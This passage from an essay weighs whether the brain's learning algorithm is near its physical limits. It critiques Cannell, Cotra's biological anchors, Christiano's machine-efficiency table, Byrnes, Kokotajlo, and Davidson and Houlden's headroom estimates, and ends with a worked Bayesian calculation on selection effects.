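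Some of Cannell's biological examples don't hold up well. He compares the best research solar cells, at 47.6 per cent, with an experiment in which algae reached 46.8 per cent. Zhu and colleagues allow at most 12.6 per cent for turning full sunlight into sugar, so the algae figure must measure something else. He also says that cells copy themselves at close to the thermodynamic limit, but even the lowest estimate by Kempes and colleagues of the energy used to copy DNA is about 16 times the minimum. Cannell admits he picked the solar cells and the inverted retina because his opponents had used them as examples of bad design.

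Yudkowsky, whom Cannell was answering, uses ATP synthase to argue the opposite. The enzyme is more than 1.5 billion years old and all metabolism depends on it, so it has been under long and strong selection for efficiency. Neurons are younger and, by his estimate, use about half a million times the minimum energy. General intelligence is younger still, so he expects the brain's software to be less than 1 per cent efficient.

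A design's age is a poor guide to how close it comes to physical limits, since *E. coli*'s sensing is ancient and still loses most of its information. It is also unclear how new the brain's learning algorithm is. Cannell describes the human brain as an ordinary primate brain, scaled up and trained for longer, and credits language and culture for what people achieve. If he is right, our learning algorithm is much older than our intelligence. We use it on new material, such as algebra, and selection has had hardly any time to adapt the algorithm to that.

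### What comparisons with machines can show

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computing it would take to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. One of her estimates started from the roughly 10²⁴ arithmetic operations that a brain performs in its first 30 years. She multiplied this by about 1,000, partly because human-made devices tend to be less efficient than their biological counterparts. She credited that finding to a brief investigation by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised her on the report.

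Christiano found that a machine typically needs 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass to match a given biological performance. His comparison is undated, but the newest chip in it came out in 2017. The figures in the last column of the table come from earlier sections, except the one for the dialysis machine.

| Machine and measure | Christiano's estimate, in orders of magnitude | Revised estimate |
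|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine, energy | 3 worse | about 1.4 worse |
| Artificial heart, energy | 1 to 2 worse | not revised |
| Locomotion, energy | 2 worse | about 0.3 worse (walking robots) |
| Photodetector, overall | 3 to 4 worse | better or worse, depending on the task |
| Solar panel, efficiency | 1 better | 1 to 1.4 better |
| Solar panel, time to repay its energy | 4 worse | about 2 worse |
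| Computer chip, operations per joule | 1 to 2 worse | 0.3 worse to 0.7 better |

The dialysis estimate shows how rough the method was. A machine that draws 2 to 3 kilowatts for ten hours a week averages up to about 170 watts. Christiano guessed that kidneys use 0.5 watts, because they make up about 0.5 per cent of the body's weight, which would mean the machine uses several hundred times as much energy as the organs. But kidneys take 7 to 10 per cent of the body's resting energy, or 6 to 8 watts, so the machine uses only 20 to 30 times as much.

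The chip estimate has changed because chips have improved. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second on 20 watts, it is about 2 million times as efficient as a desktop processor from 2000, 300 times as efficient as the V100, the 2017 chip that Christiano used, and only twice as efficient as Nvidia's Rubin chip of 2026. If it performs 10¹⁴ operations a second, Rubin is five times as efficient as the brain. Part of the improvement in chips comes from using less precise numbers. Even so, the gap that Christiano measured mostly reflects how far engineers had got by 2017, so we can't use it to judge how close the brain is to a limit.

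The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a different objection in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021). Multiplying by 1,000 because machines are generally inefficient would count the same inefficiency twice. Suppose matching a brain takes 10¹⁵ operations a second and a chip manages 5 billion operations per joule. The chip then needs 200 kilowatts, already 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts, and the extra factor would raise this to 200 megawatts. Byrnes adds that the same learning algorithm, given the same data, should learn equally well on any hardware. Comparing kidneys with dialysis machines therefore has little bearing on how many examples a learner needs. Cotra gave the estimate based on a human lifetime a weight of only 5 per cent.

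### Why an efficient brain might still be easy to replace

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, the AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2021) argues that the brain's efficiency is almost no evidence of how hard it is to build a useful substitute. Even if a simple network ten times the size of a brain, trained for ten times as long, could do everything a person can, evolution would still have produced the small and intricate brains we have. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy and wouldn't fit through the birth canal, and an animal with a childhood ten times longer would probably die before it finished learning. The brain would therefore look the same whether or not an easy substitute existed.

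Kokotajlo's main example is flight. His research assistant collected the power and weight of early engines, and found that aeroplanes first flew at about the time engines matched bird muscle in power per kilogram. A nineteenth-century sceptic could have pointed out that birds also soar without flapping, steer through gusts and repair their own wings, and that nobody knew how to copy any of this. Engineers managed without most of these other abilities. Kokotajlo calls this weak evidence because it is a single case, and would like someone to check whether flight was typical.

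He accepts that some properties of the brain may be both necessary and hard to copy. His best candidate is learning from little data, because a machine that needed a century of experience to learn to run a company would be out of date before it could do the job well.

Kokotajlo's argument is about how difficult the brain is to replace, but the evolutionary pressures he lists are also relevant to how much better than the brain a learner could be. Skull size, food and the length of childhood limit animals but not machines, so a brain could be the best possible under those limits and still be far from the best possible learner. A short childhood favours learning from few examples (sample efficiency), so we should most expect brains to do well at that.

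### The case for and against a near-optimal learner

Learning meets several of the conditions for selection to bring a trait near its limit. It is ancient, and almost every animal with a nervous system does it. The brain makes up about a fiftieth of a person's weight but uses about a fifth of their energy at rest, so a brain that learned poorly would use a lot of energy for little benefit. The same changes in synapses help an animal find food, avoid predators and recognise its relatives, so a better rule for making those changes could bring many benefits.

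But the brain has to do all these jobs with the same tissue, while also controlling the body and making the animal want to eat and reproduce. Kokotajlo suggests that much of the brain's complexity may serve to produce these desires rather than to make the brain more capable. The best learner also depends on the environment, so selection had no single standard of good learning to converge on.

The brain's learning rules are restricted too. As far as neuroscientists know, a synapse changes mainly in response to signals that reach it, such as the activity of the two cells it joins and chemicals released nearby. Artificial networks usually learn by gradient descent, which calculates how much each connection contributed to the error and adjusts them all accordingly. In simple models, a learner that receives only an overall score has to discover by trial which of its N connections helped, and needs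 roughly N times as many trials as gradient descent. The brain probably does much better than that, but nobody knows how close it comes to gradient descent.

Slow neurons also ruled out a class of algorithms. Byrnes points out that a fast processor can imitate a slow parallel one by doing its many small jobs in turn, but a slow parallel processor can't imitate a long chain of fast steps. A chip can take hundreds of millions of steps in a row in the time a brain needs for a hundred. If the best way to learn something takes a million steps in a row, evolution could not have used it, however long it searched. Byrnes gives the example of a circuit of about 30 neurons that produces a rhythm by passing a wave of activity around a loop, whereas a computer can produce the same rhythm with one line of code that calculates a sine.

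Cannell replies that long chains of steps waste hardware. A modern chip has around 100 billion transistors, and a program that does one thing at a time leaves nearly all of them idle. The most capable AI systems run on highly parallel networks, much as brains do. But a machine can combine the two approaches. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, uses a parallel network to judge positions and a step-by-step search to look ahead. Nobody has shown that long chains of steps would help learning in general as much as they help with board games.

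In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes describes two schools of thought. One expects AI to become far more efficient than the brain, because there was little evolutionary pressure for us to be good at writing code or inventing things. The other expects AI to stay far less efficient for a long time, because evolution filled the brain with finely tuned machinery. Byrnes mostly rejects the second view, but he doesn't conclude that the brain is badly designed and has limited sympathy for the first. He guesses that dropping irrelevant work, such as processing smells, would save about a factor of two. Faster hardware might matter much more, since he thinks the whole cerebellum, which contains at least half of the brain's neurons, is largely a way of coping with slow signals.

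Single tasks can leave much more room for improvement. Byrnes quotes Christiano's remark that a computation much smaller than an insect's brain can play chess far better than any person. Byrnes found this plausible after a rough check, because a superhuman chess network needs fewer than 50 million parameters and a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. Christiano thought science makes better use of a human brain than chess does, but that nobody knew how much better.

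The table compares learning with four designs from earlier sections.

| Design | Tasks | Restrictions from inherited parts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1-ATPase | One | Few | Passes on nearly all the energy it receives |
| Rod cell's response | One | Few | Detects single photons |
| Compound eye | Mainly one | Every pixel needs its own lens | About 45 times coarser than one lens of the same size allows |
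| Crop photosynthesis | Several, including shading rivals | Rubisco, and two light-driven systems that compete for the same colours | Stores about 1 per cent of sunlight |
| Neural learning | Many | Slow signals and local learning rules | Unknown |

Learning looks more like the compound eye and photosynthesis than like F1-ATPase. In the first two, natural selection produced good designs from the available parts, and the largest gains came from a different kind of device. Improving the leaf's own chemistry made tobacco grow somewhat heavier, while solar panels, which use none of that chemistry, turn sunlight into electricity more than ten times as efficiently as crops store its energy. We know that a single lens and a solar cell are possible, but nobody knows whether there is an equivalent for learning.

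### One attempt to estimate the headroom

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, tried to estimate how far AI could improve on fixed hardware once AI systems do all the research. As part of this, they listed ways to improve on what a person learns in 30 years and guessed how much each could add.

| Improvement | Guessed gain | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
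| More data for the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000 times | Data |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 times | Data |
| Better-quality data | 3 to 300 times | Data |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times | Algorithm |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times | Algorithm |
| Fundamental improvements to the algorithm | 3 to 30 times | Algorithm |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times | Teamwork |

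Multiplying these factors gives a gain of between 7,000 and 90 trillion times, or about 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lowered the upper figure to 10 orders of magnitude because 14 seemed extreme and some of the factors might overlap.

Most of the range comes from data. The three data factors multiply to between 90 and 300 million, compared with 27 to 30,000 for the three algorithm factors. Gains from data don't require a better learning algorithm, since someone who studies for longer from a better textbook learns more with the same brain. So only 1.4 to 4.5 of the 14 orders of magnitude are room for improvement in the algorithm itself.

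The largest data factor also rests on a doubtful analogy. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained hundreds of language models, including one called Chinchilla, and fitted a formula to their errors:

error = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28,

where N is the number of adjustable connections and D is the number of pieces of text. The best balance is about 20 pieces of text per connection. Davidson and Houlden treat the brain as a model with 10¹⁴ connections and 10⁹ pieces of data, one for each second of 30 years. By this standard the brain is far too large for its data, and a better-balanced model could match it with 30,000 to 100,000 times less computing.

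According to the formula, that better-balanced model would have about 250 million connections and train on about 8 billion pieces of data. That is a quarter as many connections as a honeybee has synapses, and it is very hard to believe that such a small network would match a human brain. The model would also need eight times as much data as a person gets, so it would save computing but not data. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain may follow a completely different rule. They also say that their total describes how much more a learner could achieve with the same computing, and that the savings in computing for the same ability could be much smaller. Yet they support this factor by calculating how much computing could be saved for the same ability.

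The algorithm factors are guesses too. Davidson and Houlden list physical constraints on the brain: slow signals, local learning rules and an inability to use one set of connection strengths in several places at once. They also note that computer hardware has constraints too, and that evolution shaped the brain's hardware and software together, while a software-only improvement can't change the hardware. They say the combined effect is hard to know, and suggest a factor of 3 to 100.

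For human variation, they estimate that doubling the brain's lifetime computing adds about 30 IQ points. A gain of 100 points would then take 2^(100/30), or about 10, times the computing. But IQ scores rank people against each other, and roughly one person in 80 billion would score 100 points above average, so nobody can check what such a score would mean. A commenter on Cannell's post asked why AI could not go further in whatever direction separates Einstein from an average person. Cannell answered that ability seems to level off among the very best, since 100 billion people have lived and none was clearly ten times better than the other great scientists.

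To support the possibility of fundamental improvements, they argue that evolution searches blindly, citing the giraffe's laryngeal nerve, and that the genome limits how complicated the brain's algorithm can be, while AI could write a much longer one. But a longer algorithm isn't necessarily better, and the nerve is hardly a typical example, since it is one of the most famous bad designs in biology.

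Multiplying the three factors also assumes that they don't overlap. A mutation that sped up signals, for example, would count as both human variation and freedom from a physical constraint. And since each of the three ranges starts at 3, the list assumes at least a 27-fold improvement before any evidence is considered, which rules out the possibility that the brain's algorithm is already nearly as good as it can be.

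Davidson and Houlden call the distance to the limit a massive uncertainty. One reason they give for doubt is that such gains would be far larger than any on record. The largest they cite is a hundredfold improvement in training efficiency over three years. Nobody seems to have published a point-by-point reply to their list. The closest to a rival view came earlier in 2025 from Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubted that AI-driven software progress would last more than one order of magnitude. But progress can stall long before it reaches a limit, so there could be a lot of headroom even if Erdil and Barnett are right.

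### How much the reference class should move us

A small calculation shows that a handful of famous designs can add little evidence about the brain's learning. Suppose we start by thinking two views of evolution equally likely. On the optimistic view, 60 per cent of designs are within a factor of ten of their physical limits, and on the pessimistic view, 30 per cent are. The chance that the brain's learning is within a factor of ten of its limit is then 45 per cent.

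Suppose someone shows us six designs near their limits. If they chose the six at random, each is twice as likely on the optimistic view, so together they favour that view by 64 to 1 (2⁶). But the designs may be related. For example, rods, cones and the fly's H1 cell all serve vision, and physicists studied them partly because their limits are easy to calculate. Six related designs might provide only as much evidence as two independent ones, which would favour the optimistic view by 4 to 1.

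The person may also have examined several designs and shown us only the successes. If they examined three designs for each success, the chance of finding at least one is 94 per cent on the optimistic view and 66 per cent on the pessimistic view, so each success favours the optimistic view by only 1.4 to 1. If they examined ten, they would almost certainly have found a success on either view, so finding one is almost no evidence for either view.

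| How the six cases were chosen | Chance that the optimistic view is right | Chance that the brain's learning is near its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing any cases | 50% | 45% |
| Independent and random | 98% | 60% |
| Related, worth two cases | 80% | 54% |
| Related, each the best of three | 67% | 50% |
| Related, each the best of ten | 51% | 45% |

Even if we were certain that the optimistic view was right, the chance that learning is near its limit would rise only to 60 per cent, because on that view 40 per cent of designs are far from their limits. More extreme views would produce larger shifts. If the two views put the share of designs near their limits at 90 and 10 per cent, finding that one randomly chosen design was near its limit would raise the chance for learning from 50 to 82 per cent. But the designs we have already looked at vary too much for either extreme to be plausible.

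The same reasons for caution apply to bad designs, so the laryngeal nerve is no better as evidence of much room for improvement than ATP synthase is of little. The enzyme survey is a fairer sample, with thousands of measurements showing how often selection brings an enzyme close to the diffusion limit. But a brain is not much like an enzyme, which weakens the survey as evidence about the brain's learning.
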